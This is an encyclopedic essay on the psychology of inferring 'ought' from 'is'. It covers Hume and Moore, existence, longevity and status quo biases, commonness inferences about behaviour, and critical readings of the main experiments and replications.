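# Psychological biases behind inferences from what is to what ought to be

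## The step from fact to value, and when it counts as a bias

People often judge a thing good or right because it exists, has lasted, is common or is already in place. In doing so they make an is-to-ought inference, moving from a claim about how things are to a claim about how they should be. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century over whether this inference is ever legitimate. Psychologists study how readily people make it and why. Is-to-ought inferences also matter for artificial intelligence, because companies train language models partly on the judgments of raters, people who score or compare texts. A rater who doesn't notice that a moral argument lacks a premise linking fact to value may reward a model for omitting it.

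A familiar example is "people have always done this, so it is right". In full, the argument runs:

1. People have always done this.
2. Whatever people have always done is right.
3. Therefore this is right.

The speaker utters lines 1 and 3. Line 2 is the bridge premise, an often unstated value claim that would connect the facts to the conclusion about what should be. Adding line 2 makes the argument valid, meaning that nobody can consistently accept lines 1 and 2 and reject line 3. But line 2 looks false once someone writes it down. *Why Do People Tend to Infer "Ought" From "Is"?* (Tworek and Cimpian, 2016) cites slavery and child labour, both common through much of history. The speaker could weaken line 2 to "what people have always done is usually right", which is compatible with those examples, but then line 3 must be weakened to "this is probably right". The original sentence doesn't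 show which version the speaker meant.

### What Hume's observation shows

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in Book III, Part I of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), complained that moral writers reason for a while about God or human affairs using "is" and "is not", then suddenly use "ought" in every sentence. He called the change "imperceptible" and asked for a reason why the new kind of claim should follow from claims of an entirely different kind.

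Hume's point about "is" and "ought" is narrower than its fame suggests. The philosopher Charles Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought* (2011), reads it as a remark about logic. Hume's readers took it for granted that the conclusion of a valid argument contains nothing that the premises lack, so an "ought" cannot appear in the conclusion unless one appears in the premises. Pigden compares "Fritz is a bachelor, therefore Fritz has no wife". That argument is not valid by logic alone either, since the same form yields "Obama is a Democrat, therefore Obama has no trousers". It becomes valid once we add the definition of a bachelor as a premise. Likewise, facts alone do not entail an ought, but they can when combined with a bridge premise that links them to one. Hume's remark leaves open whether any particular bridge premise is true. Hume himself thought that morality rests on facts about what people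 approve of when they are well informed and have no stake in the matter.

Some philosophers dispute the gap. The logician Arthur Prior showed that the rule against deriving an "ought" from an "is" fails as it stands: "it is raining" entails "it is raining or you ought to pay your debts". But any other clause could replace "you ought to pay your debts" and the inference would still hold. Pigden therefore limits the rule to conclusions whose "ought" can't be replaced in this way, which keeps nearly all of Hume's point. Other philosophers tried to refute the rule outright in the mid-twentieth century, and Elqayam, Wilkinson and colleagues (2017), in *Utilitarian Moral Judgment Exclusively Coheres with Inference from Is to Ought*, still treat the logical question as open. Psychologists can study these inferences without settling that question, since people draw them whether or not logic permits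 them.

### The naturalistic fallacy is something else

Psychologists often call the inference from "is" to "ought" the naturalistic fallacy. G. E. Moore coined that phrase in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), for a mistake about definitions. He compared "good" with "yellow". A physicist can specify the light vibrations that go with yellow, but the word "yellow" does not mean those vibrations. Similarly, all good things might share some further property, such as being pleasant, but naming that property would not define "good".

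Quintelier and Zijlstra (2014), in *How (not) to argue about is/ought inferences in the cognitive sciences*, use bridge premises to distinguish Hume's objection from Moore's. Hume's point is that an argument from fact to value is invalid without a bridge premise. Moore's is that no definition of a moral word in non-moral terms is true, so a bridge premise that relies on such a definition always fails. Someone who defends a custom by its age, and states that old customs deserve respect, has met Hume's demand. Moore's objection applies only if they also claim that "right" means "customary".

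The term "naturalistic fallacy" has taken on many meanings since Moore introduced it in 1903. In *Who's Afraid of the Naturalistic Fallacy?*, Curry (2006) counted at least eight different mistakes that writers had given this name. For the psychologist David Buss it is the belief that "whatever exists should exist", for Dylan Evans the belief that natural things are good, and for Daniel Dennett the derivation of an ought from an is. Tworek and Cimpian use the term as Evans does, and warn readers not to confuse that belief with the is-to-ought inference. Their usage differs from Moore's, but they are right to separate the two, because many common practices, such as driving to work, are not natural in any obvious sense.

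Hume also complained that "natural" is ambiguous, since it can mean "not miraculous", "not rare" or "not artificial". If it means "not rare", heroic virtue is as unnatural as the worst brutality because both are unusual, so frequency cannot distinguish virtue from vice.

### A gap in the logic and a weak reason

A deductively invalid argument can still be a good one. "This looks red to me, so it is red" is invalid, as Quintelier and Zijlstra point out, but it is good reasoning until one learns that the thing is a daisy under red lamps. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible, meaning that the premise supports the conclusion without guaranteeing it, and new information can remove the support.

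Their own cases come from research on how people ought to reason. Stanovich and West observed that more intelligent people were more likely to reason logically on a certain task, and took this to suggest that people ought to do so. Oaksford and Sellen replied with a task on which people high in schizotypy, a personality trait that mildly resembles schizophrenia, reasoned more logically. The same style of argument would suggest that people ought not to reason logically on that task. Neither side claimed a proof, so neither committed Hume's fallacy. The useful question is how good a reason each fact provides for the conclusion about how people ought to reason.

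There is also nothing suspicious about leaving a value premise unsaid. When people are told that Martin's recipe will taste better if he uses olive oil, they readily infer that he should use it. Elqayam and colleagues describe the unstated steps: the oil causes the better taste, the better taste is good, so using the oil is good, so Martin should do it. In earlier experiments, the group found that people also drop such conclusions when a step fails. Participants inferred that a traveller called Sue should take malaria pills, then withdrew the advice when they learned that the pills were fakes made of sugar. In these cases, almost everybody would accept the missing premise if it were stated.

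An is-to-ought inference counts as a bias only when people give a fact more weight than it deserves. The clearest case is when the fact has no bearing on the merit of the thing being judged. A harder case is when the fact is weak evidence of merit and people treat it as strong evidence.

### One remark, two bridge premises

It can be hard to tell which premise a speaker intends, as Chief Justice John Roberts's dissent in *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015) shows. In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court gave same-sex couples the right to marry nationwide. Roberts objected that the Court was transforming an institution on which human society had rested "for millennia", among peoples as far apart as the Han Chinese and the Aztecs.

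Tworek and Cimpian open their paper with this remark. On the plain reading, which they offer only as a possibility, Roberts treats what is typical as a sign of what is good. In a note they add a Burkean reading, after the eighteenth-century statesman Edmund Burke, on which an institution's long survival is evidence of its value. The two readings need different bridge premises. The example of slavery refutes "What has always been usual is right," the premise behind the plain reading. It is an awkward case for the Burkean premise, "What has lasted this long probably serves some purpose," but does not refute it.

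The full dissent fits neither reading neatly. Roberts writes that the dissent is not about whether marriage should include same-sex couples, but about whether voters or judges should decide. The value claim behind the remark may therefore be that judges owe respect to what is long settled. Shortly afterwards, Roberts gives an argument with an explicit value premise. He lists premises that he thinks rarely need stating: the human race must procreate to survive, procreation takes a man and a woman, and a child generally does better if its parents stay together. He concludes that, for the good of children and society, sex that can lead to procreation should occur only within a lasting bond.

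The majority objected on other grounds, noting that no State had ever made the ability or the wish to have children a condition of marriage. They also argued that if past exercise defined a right, "received practices could serve as their own continued justification". This second argument counts against the plain reading of the bridge premise, but it is much weaker against the Burkean reading.

### Judging, endorsing and noticing

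A reader who agrees with Roberts's remark may have formed a value judgment from a fact, by thinking better of marriage between a man and a woman after learning how old it is. The reader may be endorsing the argument that the age of the institution supports keeping it as it was, or may have failed to notice that this argument needs a further premise. Endorsing the argument is separate from missing the gap in it, because a careful reader can see the gap, fill it with Burke's premise and endorse the argument, while another reader can miss the gap and still reject the argument out of dislike for its conclusion.

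Researchers need different questions to measure each of these. In one study, Tworek and Cimpian had adults read a factual passage reporting that 94% of Americans eat pizza, then asked them to rate from 1 to 9 whether it should be that so many Americans do. The participants had no argument to assess, so their answers show only a value judgment. A single high score doesn't show where that judgment came from, since the participant may just like pizza.

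Elqayam and colleagues came closer to measuring endorsement. Their participants read about Ben, an anthropologist living among a sect whose religious diet gives many of its members scurvy, and learned that more fruit and vegetables would save them from it. One task asked whether it follows that Ben should get them to eat more of these, and another asked whether it would be morally right for him to do so. Separating the tasks was a good decision, but neither measures whether participants notice the missing bridge premise, that curing scurvy is good. A participant who answers "definitely follows" may have noticed it and thought it too obvious to mention. To measure noticing, researchers would have to ask people what an argument leaves out, or test whether their ratings change when the bridge premise is absent or plainly false.

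### How an experiment can reveal the bias

Asking people what they think of old or common things is not enough to show that they value things for being old or common, because these things differ from new and rare ones in many other ways. Another of Tworek and Cimpian's studies paired giving roses on Valentine's Day, which is typical, with giving sweaters, which is not. The pairing suited their aim of testing whether people's style of explanation predicts their judgments of typical behaviour in particular. But a higher rating for roses would not by itself show that people approve of what is common, since roses may just be better presents.

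The cleaner method is to keep the object the same and change one fact about it. For example, researchers could give all participants the same description of a rule that closes a market street to cars on Sundays, but tell a random half that the city has adopted it and the other half that the city considered and rejected it. If those who think the rule exists rate it higher, that is evidence of existence bias, judging something better because it exists or is expected to exist. Changing the rule's age from five years to fifty tests for longevity bias, judging something better because it has existed for longer. Changing the share of cities that have such a rule tests for a commonness inference, judging a behaviour right because most people, or most members of a group, do it. Researchers could also ask participants to choose between the closure and an open street, varying only which option is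 labelled "current policy". If participants favour an option more when it has the label, that is status quo bias, favouring an option because it is already in place.

Random assignment spreads every other difference between people, such as their politics or their fondness for cars, evenly across the groups, apart from chance. If the gap between the group averages is too large to be due to chance, it must come from the fact the researchers varied. The gap may not be an error, though, because a participant who hears that the rule has lasted fifty years may sensibly guess that it causes few problems. The case for calling the effect a bias is stronger when participants can judge the merit for themselves, as they can with a tune they have just heard, or when the researchers give everyone the same information about how well the thing works.

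Psychologists usually report the size of such a gap as the effect size d, the difference between the two group averages in standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average):

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

In their fourth study, Tworek and Cimpian randomly assigned 267 adults to one of two mock questionnaires. One gave explanations from history and marketing for common customs, for example that people give flowers because florists advertise well. The other mentioned the same customs without explaining them. Everyone then rated whether six common habits, such as eating pizza, were good or as they should be. The average rating was 5.45 after the historical explanations and 5.78 after the neutral text, a difference of 0.33 points. With a standard deviation of about 1.2, this gives a d of 0.27, which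 is small by the usual rule of thumb (0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large). If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the neutral group would outscore a random person from the other group about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

In Tworek and Cimpian's first study, of 122 adults, those who relied more on the inherence heuristic, the habit of explaining a pattern by the built-in features of the things in it, also tended to approve more of common habits. The correlation was r = .30, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relation, so each measure accounts for 9% (r squared) of the variation in the other. The link held after Tworek and Cimpian adjusted for education, fluid intelligence, political views and belief in a just world. However, a correlation cannot show which of the two produces the other, or whether something else produces both, and the adjustment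 covers only the factors they measured.

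## Judging things good because they exist or have lasted

Much of the evidence for existence bias and longevity bias comes from three psychologists, Scott Eidelman, Christian Crandall and Jennifer Pattershall. In five experiments they published in 2009, people rated things more highly when they believed those things existed, were likely or were common. In five more, published in 2010, people rated things more highly when they learned that those things were older. The things rated were as different as university rules and chocolate.

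In daily life, what exists is often better than what might replace it. The blog post *Status Quo Institution Bias* gives the example of a car, whose owner does well to keep its current parts rather than swap them for random objects, because somebody fitted those parts to do a job. A general liking for existing things is therefore weak evidence of bias, so Eidelman and colleagues varied only what people believed about a thing.

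### Existing, likely and common things

Two of the 2009 experiments compared an existing state with an alternative. One task from that paper concerned a degree requirement, and Blanchar, Eidelman and Allen (2024) adapted it in *Social change requires more justification than maintaining the status quo*. In their version, some students read that their university required 32 credit hours in the main subject and might raise this to 38 to give students more expertise. Others read that it required 38 and might drop to 32 to give them more breadth. Both groups learned that the change would not affect current students. They then marked on a scale from 1 to 9 which requirement was "good", "right" and "the way things ought to be".

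If students favour 38 when it is current and 32 when that is current, the merits of the numbers can't explain their preference. A wish to avoid adjusting to a new rule can't explain it either, since current students would be exempt. In both experiments from 2009, people rated the existing state higher. Some of this preference may be sensible, because a student who knows nothing about designing a degree could assume that the university had reasons for the current number.

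Another of the 2009 experiments looked at what people expect rather than what exists. Eidelman and colleagues proposed that imagining an event makes it seem more likely, and that the more likely an event seems, the better people think it would be. The second claim is the one that matters for existence bias, and it is harder to establish. Picturing an event also makes it more vivid and familiar, and either could make it more appealing even if it seemed no more likely. Wishful thinking could produce a correlation between likelihood and goodness too, since people may expect an event because they want it. A cleaner test would leave out imagination and tell one random group that a plan has an 80% chance of going ahead and another that it has a 20% chance.

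In the next experiment, the more common a form was in the description participants read, the more attractive they found it. This is harder to explain as a sensible guess. A university has reasons for its rules, but the number of copies of a shape is little evidence of how it looks, which participants could see for themselves. They were also not copying anyone, since a form is not a behaviour. The last experiment extended the result to taste. Eidelman and colleagues concluded that "the status quo is seen as good, right, attractive, tasty, and desirable".

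That list mixes two kinds of judgment. Calling a degree requirement "the way things ought to be" because it is current is an is-to-ought inference, but a taster who enjoys a flavour more because it is established draws no conclusion about what anybody should do. The results on beauty and taste are therefore direct evidence only about liking. They bear indirectly on moral judgment, because they suggest that the preference doesn't depend on reasoning about universities or the wisdom of administrators.

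### Adding years

People may also judge something to be better the longer it has existed. In the first experiment of Eidelman, Pattershall and Crandall's *Longer is better* (2010), participants again preferred the current university requirement to the alternative, and their preference was stronger when they believed the requirement had been in place for longer. Each of the remaining four experiments was designed to rule out an explanation that the previous one had left open, according to *Longer is Better?*, the University of Arkansas's announcement of the research.

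The degree experiment did not rule out loss aversion, the tendency to give a possible loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Someone comparing two requirements may stick with the current one for fear of what a change would cost, without thinking it any better. So the researchers removed the choice. According to Pacific Standard's *Lure of Tradition*, 91 students at the University of Maine read a short essay that described acupuncture as 250, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 years old. They then responded to three statements, including "I think acupuncture is a good technique". The older they believed acupuncture to be, the better they rated it. Using four ages helped because it let the researchers show a steady rise and not just a difference between "old" and "new".

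But a treatment may last because it works, so a student might take a 2,000-year history as evidence in its favour. That evidence may be weak, since bloodletting also lasted a long time, but the acupuncture experiment can't show whether students gave it too much weight.

The researchers next studied things whose quality should not depend on their age. They showed 29 University of Arkansas students a reproduction of *Moon Landscape*, a little-known painting by the German artist Max Beckmann. A single line at the top of the questionnaire dated the work to either 1905 or 2005. Students who believed the earlier date found the painting more pleasing. In another experiment, people rated a live oak more beautiful the older they believed it to be.

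Eidelman and colleagues saw that another explanation was still possible. People might infer that an old painting has survived because earlier generations admired it, or that an old tree still stands because nobody wanted to cut it down. They would then be trusting other people's taste, which the researchers accepted might count as a "reasoned position".

Eidelman and colleagues ran a taste test in which everyone ate the same brand of chocolate. Half had heard that it had been on the market for 73 years and half that it had been there for three. (Pacific Standard gives the launch dates as 1937 and 2003, which fit the longer period but not the shorter one.) People who thought the brand was old rated the chocolate higher. When the researchers then asked for reasons, participants mostly named taste, texture and sweetness, and smell. Nobody volunteered the age of the brand or the opinions of other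 customers. Participants thought taste mattered more when they believed the brand was older, but its supposed age didn't change the importance of any other reason. Eidelman and colleagues concluded that people's evaluations were separate from their reasoning in this study.

The chocolate experiment is the most striking of the five, but it doesn't rule out an inference from survival to quality as firmly as claimed. A person who hears that a brand has lasted 73 years may expect good chocolate, and that expectation may change how the chocolate tastes. Asked for a reason, the same person would honestly say "the taste". Participants could therefore have made the inference before tasting without it showing in their answers. Bad chocolate brands also tend to go out of business, so a brand's age can be evidence of its quality, which makes the chocolate more like acupuncture than like the oak.

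The answers show that people can rate an older thing more highly without offering its age as an argument. This matters for the distinction between judging, endorsing and noticing. In the chocolate experiment, the brand's age affected people's judgments even though nobody endorsed the claim that old brands are better, and nobody was shown an argument with a gap to notice.

The painting experiment has a different weakness. It had only 29 participants, about 15 in each group. Researchers normally accept a gap as real if p is below .05, meaning that a gap at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time if the date made no difference. In groups of 15, a gap has to reach roughly d = 0.76 to pass that test, which is close to what psychologists call a large effect. If the true effect were d = 0.3, an experiment of this size would detect it only about 12% of the time, and whenever it did,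 it would overstate the effect by a factor of at least two and a half. The result is some evidence that a painting's date affects how much people like it, but very little evidence of how large the effect is.

### Belief and familiarity

People tend to like things more after encountering them repeatedly. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect, and the best-known paper on it is by Robert Zajonc (1968). The effect is an obvious alternative to existence bias as an explanation for why people prefer what exists. People have seen existing customs but never the ones that might replace them. They also encounter common things more often than rare ones, and have had more time to encounter old things than new ones. A person with no opinion about existence or age could therefore prefer whatever exists, is common or is old, just from having seen more of it.

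To separate the effect of exposure from that of belief, an experiment must keep exposure equal and vary only what people believe. The painting experiment does this well. Every student saw the same reproduction of a little-known work, and only one line of text differed between the groups. If repeated exposure fully explained the effect, that line should have made no difference. In the experiment on common and rare forms, participants read how common a form was but did not see it more often. The acupuncture essays also differed only in the number of years, and random assignment guards against differences between the groups in earlier experience of acupuncture.

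The imagination experiment is less helpful here because imagining an event is a kind of exposure to it, so a higher rating afterwards could come from familiarity.

Feelings of familiarity are a further complication, because someone who learns that a chocolate brand dates from 1937 may think they have come across it before and like it more for that reason. Felt familiarity would then differ even though actual exposure is equal. Researchers could check this by asking participants how familiar the brand seemed, then testing whether its age still affected ratings among people who gave the same answer. The problem is smaller for an obscure painting, since a date of 1905 gives a student little reason to think they have seen it.

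This is not evidence against mere exposure as a separate effect. Mere exposure can occur without any belief about what exists, and existence bias can occur without repeated contact, so both can affect the same person. Someone who grew up with a national holiday has encountered it every year and also knows that it is old. Outside the laboratory, it would be very hard to say how much each effect contributes to their fondness for it.

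### Torture, capitalism and caste

Eidelman and colleagues were worried about the effect on politics, and warned that age "may confer legitimacy on otherwise undesirable practices", such as torture. They had in mind a 2009 study in which the psychologists Crandall, Eidelman, Linda Skitka and Scott Morgan tested whether Americans would accept torture more readily if they thought of it as established. According to the blog post *Effectiveness framing and attitudes toward torture* (2013), some respondents read that American soldiers had used torture over a long period, while others read that it was unique to the War on Terror. Those who read that it was a long-standing practice viewed torture more favourably.

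This is much closer to an is-to-ought inference than judging the taste of chocolate is. Many people also already hold moral views on the question, which makes it more impressive that a description could shift those views at all.

However, the description may also have suggested that torture works, since readers might suppose that an army would have dropped an ineffective method after decades of use. The same blog post describes an experiment its writer ran with students. Those who read that torture had helped to locate Osama bin Laden viewed it more favourably than those who read that it had not. A long history could therefore raise support by suggesting effectiveness, without anyone thinking that old practices are right because they are old. The bridge premise would then be "what works against terrorists is acceptable", which is a different premise, though many people reject it too. To find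 out which premise people relied on, researchers would have to tell everyone the same thing about whether torture produces useful information and vary only its history.

John Blanchar and Eidelman tested the idea on whole social systems in *Perceived system longevity increases system justification and the legitimacy of inequality* (2013). In one study, they used a timeline to make the foundations of capitalism look older or more recent. People who saw the older version thought capitalism more legitimate and scored higher on economic system justification, a measure of how fair someone considers existing economic arrangements. In the other study, they varied how old the Indian caste system seemed. Both Indian and American participants saw the system as more legitimate when they believed it was older.

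The American half of that study is more informative. According to a well-known theory, people defend their own society because believing it is unjust is uncomfortable. That could explain why Indians defend caste or why Americans defend capitalism, but it can't easily explain why Americans think better of the caste system after learning that it is older, because they don't live under it. A general habit of treating age as a sign of merit would explain both the Indian and American results.

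Caste's age is also weak evidence that it is good. A therapy that patients are free to abandon has to please at least some of them to last, but a hierarchy can last because the people at the top have the power to maintain it, however much the people at the bottom suffer. Its age is then evidence of stability or force, but little evidence of justice. People who think better of caste because it is old are probably giving its age too much weight.

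In later work, Blanchar and Eidelman measured longevity bias as a trait by asking people how far they agreed with the assumptions behind it (*Implications Of Longevity Bias For Explaining, Evaluating, And Responding To Social Inequality*, 2021). Those who agreed more were more likely to explain inequality by internal causes and to regard it as good and right. Blanchar and Eidelman argue that this view of inequality in turn dampens moral outrage and the wish for change.

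The order of those steps is an interpretation, because Blanchar and Eidelman did not vary anyone's belief about longevity in this study. The influence could run the other way, since a person who is comfortable with inequality may find it convenient to agree that "it has always been like this." The 2013 experiments support their preferred direction better, because the researchers controlled the age that people saw.

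The questionnaire and the experiments also measure different things. Someone who agrees that long-standing arrangements are better has explicitly accepted a bridge premise, which the chocolate tasters did not do. A person could disagree with every item on the questionnaire and still enjoy the older brand more, so a low score does not show that someone is immune to the bias.

Longevity bias need not favour the current order. Blanchar and Eidelman (2019), in *Everything in Its Right Place*, a book chapter on tradition and inequality, suggest that people who want social change could also use the bias. They could, for example, present a reform as the return of an older custom. If the bias is real, this should work even when the reform's history has no bearing on its merits.

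### People who resist change and people who welcome it

Eidelman and colleagues describe "longer is better" as a common-sense rule of thumb that people often apply without being aware of it. *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016), published in *Social Influence*, is the main challenge to the implication that nearly everybody does this. In two studies, people who resist change rated common or long-standing things more favourably, as expected, but people who accept change rated them less favourably.

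A reversed effect undermines the original account more than a weak one would. If people who accept change merely showed less of the bias, everybody could still have it to some degree. But if they rate things lower for being old, then people differ in whether they count age for or against something, and the average effect depends on who takes part.

Suppose, for example, that calling a practice old raises ratings by 0.6 points among people who resist change and lowers them by 0.2 points among everyone else. In a sample split evenly between the two groups, the average rating would rise by 0.2 points, and the researchers might report a longevity bias. If only a quarter of the sample resisted change, the rise and fall would cancel, and the researchers would find no average effect even though age had affected ratings in both groups.

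The reversal has at least two possible explanations. Perhaps everyone starts by assuming that what exists is good, and people who like change then overcorrect for that assumption. Or perhaps people share no starting assumption and simply consult their feelings about tradition. Only the first explanation fits Eidelman's rule of thumb. An experiment with a time limit could help decide between them. If the reversal is a correction, it takes effort, so it should shrink when people have to answer quickly or while doing something else. If it reflects a dislike of old things, hurrying people should make no difference.

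The 2016 paper also reanalyses data published earlier in *Social Influence*. Americans who identified more strongly as Republicans were the ones who favoured a long-standing practice. The researchers treat Republican identity as a sign of resistance to change. The torture study appeared in that journal, so the practice was probably torture, which would make the analysis hard to interpret. Republicans and Democrats disagreed about the War on Terror for many reasons unrelated to a taste for tradition. "Our soldiers have done this for years" might appeal to a person's trust in the military, which would also correlate with party loyalty. The two new studies are better evidence because they concern resistance to change more directly.

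Even there, researchers can't randomly assign people to be resistant to change, so a correlated trait, such as respect for authority, might explain the difference between the groups.

A much larger body of data fits the idea that attitudes to change matter. In *Individual Differences in the Resistance to Social Change and Acceptance of Inequality Predict System Legitimacy Differently Depending on the Social Structure*, Brandt and Reyna analysed data from 144,367 people in 27 European countries and ran four experiments with 475 more. People who resisted social change saw their social system as more legitimate, whether the society was more equal or less so. They therefore seem to approve of the established order as such. However, people may resist change because they already approve of their society, so the correlation across countries doesn't show that they approve of it because it exists.

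Whether something exists and how long it has existed seem to affect how good people think it is, but not in the same direction for everyone. The claim that people think what lasts is good therefore describes averages in particular samples, and may not be true of a given person.

### How well the results hold up

The strongest check on a finding is a direct replication, which repeats the original procedure as closely as possible. Ideally, the researchers also preregister it, filing their hypothesis and analysis plan before they collect data so that they can't adjust either to fit the results. A conceptual replication tests the same idea with a changed procedure. It can show that a finding is general, but when it fails, researchers can always blame the change.

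The later experiments on existing states are conceptual replications, and their results are mixed. *Longer is better*, by the same team, again found a preference for an existing degree requirement. When Blanchar and colleagues repeated the task in 2024 with 137 students, they found no preference for whichever requirement was in place (p = .659), though their other two studies, on a council election and a billboard law, found a preference of about half a standard deviation for the existing option. Only about 90 of the 137 students read about an existing requirement, so the study had a good chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.6 but not one of d = 0.3. Its null result therefore counts against a large effect but does not refute the 2009 result. Eidelman worked on the 2024 studies, which makes it harder to attribute the null result to hostile or careless researchers.

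One possible explanation, based on the 2016 findings, is that a group of students who mostly welcome change might show no average preference for the current rule. But this explanation is too easy to invoke after the results are known. To test it, researchers would have to measure students' resistance to change in advance and use it to predict which of them will prefer the current rule.

The simplest improvement would be a larger sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.3 between two groups, researchers need about 350 people in total, roughly twelve times as many as saw the Beckmann painting. A study that uses only a painting, a line of text and a short questionnaire would be easy to run with that many people.

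### If what exists seems good, why do people imagine improvements?

One line of research seems at first to point the other way. The psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Ethan Ludwin-Peery asked people how ordinary things could be different, and found that they mostly describe how things could be better. Their self-published paper, *Things could be better* (2022), covers eight main studies, with public data, materials and preregistrations.

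First, 91 people listed things they often think about or use, which produced 52 items such as "your phone", "people" and "the economy". Another 243 people each said how six randomly chosen items could be different, then rated each change from −3 (much worse) to 3 (much better). The average rating was positive for every item and for 90% of participants. Even for pets, the item people rated highest in its current state, participants imagined improvements such as better health, more patience about food and immortality.

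One obvious objection is that "How could your phone be different?" sounds like a request for suggestions. When Mastroianni and Ludwin-Peery asked 169 people, a slight majority took "different" to mean "better". They then ran the study again with 158 people, asking half how things could be "better or worse" and half how they could be "worse or better", and the ratings hardly changed. In another study, 154 people reported recent thoughts about how something could be better or worse, and two thirds of those thoughts were about improvement. The pattern also appeared among 95 Polish participants who answered in English and 307 people in China who answered in Mandarin.

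It is also not because improvements come to mind more easily. In one study, 187 people listed as many changes as they could for a small bonus. Those asked for improvements listed about 5 on average, compared with 5.5 for those asked for ways things could be worse or just different.

These results would refute the claim that people think whatever exists is the best it could be. They are compatible with existence bias, since people can rate a thing slightly higher because it exists and still see plenty to improve. In the degree experiment, the researchers chose both requirements and swapped which one was current, so that neither had an advantage on its merits, whereas Mastroianni and Ludwin-Peery let people invent the alternatives, such as phones with brighter screens and YouTube without adverts. A student can prefer a 32-hour requirement to a 38-hour one because it is the current rule and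 still think that the university would be better if it were free.

People can also imagine an improvement without expecting it. When participants estimated how likely their imagined improvements were, the most common answer was 0%. This is compatible with the extended form of existence bias, in which people think better of what they expect to happen. People can enjoy imagining a talking pet, for example, without considering it a real alternative to the pet they have.

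The findings on politics also suggest that these are separate habits. Mastroianni and Ludwin-Peery found that people's politics made no difference to how much they imagined improvements, whereas in the 2016 analysis, stronger Republican identity was associated with favouring a long-standing practice. If both results are right, people who favour long-standing practices imagine improvements as much as anyone else.

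Existence bias may still be in some tension with Mastroianni and Ludwin-Peery's suggestion that people get used to good things because they keep imagining better ones. Imagining better things would make people less satisfied with what they have, while existence bias would make them more satisfied. One experiment could measure both effects on the same object. Researchers could take an improvement that participants often propose, such as a bendable phone, and describe it to new participants either as a product already on sale or as an idea that no company has adopted. Existence bias predicts a higher rating for the phone on sale. If the researchers then asked how that phone could be different, *Things could be better* predicts that people would immediately think of ways to improve it.

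## Judging behaviour right because it is common

In the 2009 experiments on existence bias, people found a shape more attractive when they read that it was common. Tworek and Cimpian similarly found that people tended to judge typical customs good. Behaviour is harder to study than shapes, because an observer who learns that many people do something can also guess what those people approve of. An experiment has to separate that guess from the observer's own moral judgment.

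### What people do and what they approve of

Psychologists distinguish the descriptive norm, which is what people do, from the injunctive norm, which is what people approve or disapprove of. In a library, most visitors speak quietly (descriptive) and want others to do the same (injunctive). The two norms usually agree, though someone may think that most people approve of sustainable shopping but few do it.

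An injunctive norm in this sense is still a fact about people. A survey could show that most diners approve of tipping, and a reader could accept the result while thinking that tipping is wrong. So someone who infers that most people approve of a behaviour because most people do it is inferring one factual claim from another. They make a commonness inference only if they conclude that the behaviour is right.

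Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015) used the implicit association test, a timed sorting task, and found that participants strongly associated "common" with "moral". In further experiments, participants inferred that common behaviour was approved of and that approved behaviour was common, and they tended to confuse the two when recalling what they had read. How common a behaviour was also influenced their own moral judgments. The association alone is weak evidence of bias, because most of the common behaviour people see is acceptable.

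Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) measured approval and moral judgment separately in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*. In five online experiments, about 2,270 adults read short scenarios about behaviour such as talking in a library, cheating on a test, stealing a colleague's lunch or wearing socks with sandals. They rated each behaviour on scales from 0 to 100 and answered trivia questions. They then reread the scenarios, learned that either 20% or 80% of the people in them were doing it, and rated each behaviour again. The table shows the change in ratings as an effect size (d). It omits good deeds, which participants initially rated near the top of the scale.

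| What participants rated | After learning that 80% do it | After learning that 20% do it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether most people would approve | +0.81 | −0.16 |
| How moral other people would think it | +0.47 | −0.11 (could be chance) |
| How moral they thought it themselves | +0.007 (could be chance) | −0.08 |
| How likely they were to do it | +0.08 | −0.12 |

Learning that a behaviour was common greatly raised people's estimates of how much others approved of it, but barely changed their own view of how moral it was. Inferring approval is more reasonable than inferring morality, because people seldom do openly what everyone around them condemns.

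The near-zero figure is hard to interpret because every participant received either the 80% or the 20% figure, so there was no control group to show how ratings drift when people simply answer twice. Comparing the 80% group with the 20% group removes most of that problem. In all five experiments, the higher percentage raised people's own moral ratings, by 1.4 to 6.2 points out of 100, and it raised perceived approval by 24 to 30 points. A wish to look consistent could have limited the change in moral ratings, but the same people readily changed their approval ratings. These data therefore suggest that people do infer that behaviour is right from its being common, but that the effect is small.

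### Children and invented groups

Children make a much stronger inference, at least about groups. Steven Roberts, Susan Gelman and Arnold Ho studied this in *So It Is, So It Shall Be* (2017), using two invented groups called Hibbles and Glerks. They told participants what each group typically did, such as which toys its members played with. Participants then judged a character who conformed and one who didn't, such as a Hibble who played with the Glerks' usual toys. Because the groups were invented and the toys were harmless, children had no obvious reason to object to that Hibble.

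According to the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*, children between 4 and 13 thought that characters should behave like their group and that it was bad if they did not. This tendency weakened with age, and adults did not share the children's judgments. Children also disapproved less of nonconformity when the researchers presented the characters as individuals.

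The review article *Rethinking Norm Psychology* reports that children disapproved of a group member who listened to different music, and explained their disapproval with phrases like "that's not allowed". Surprise at an unusual Hibble would not explain these reasons.

The children may have thought they had been told a rule. Adults often state rules as facts, as in "we don't draw on the walls", and "Hibbles play with these toys" could sound like one of these. A child who heard it that way would be trusting an adult about what Hibbles must do, without inferring anything from frequency. Giving children a plain count, such as "eight of these ten Hibbles chose the red toy", would reduce this problem. Deutchman and colleagues mention their earlier finding that, by the age of 6, information that a behaviour is common affects how much children think others approve of it, but perceived approval is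 also the measure on which adults' answers shift easily.

Roberts and colleagues repeated the work in China and reported in 2018 that the tendency "replicates (and varies) cross-culturally". *Should Individuals Think Like Their Group?* (Roberts, Ho and Gelman, 2021) extended the question from behaviour to belief in three preregistered studies with 303 children and adults.

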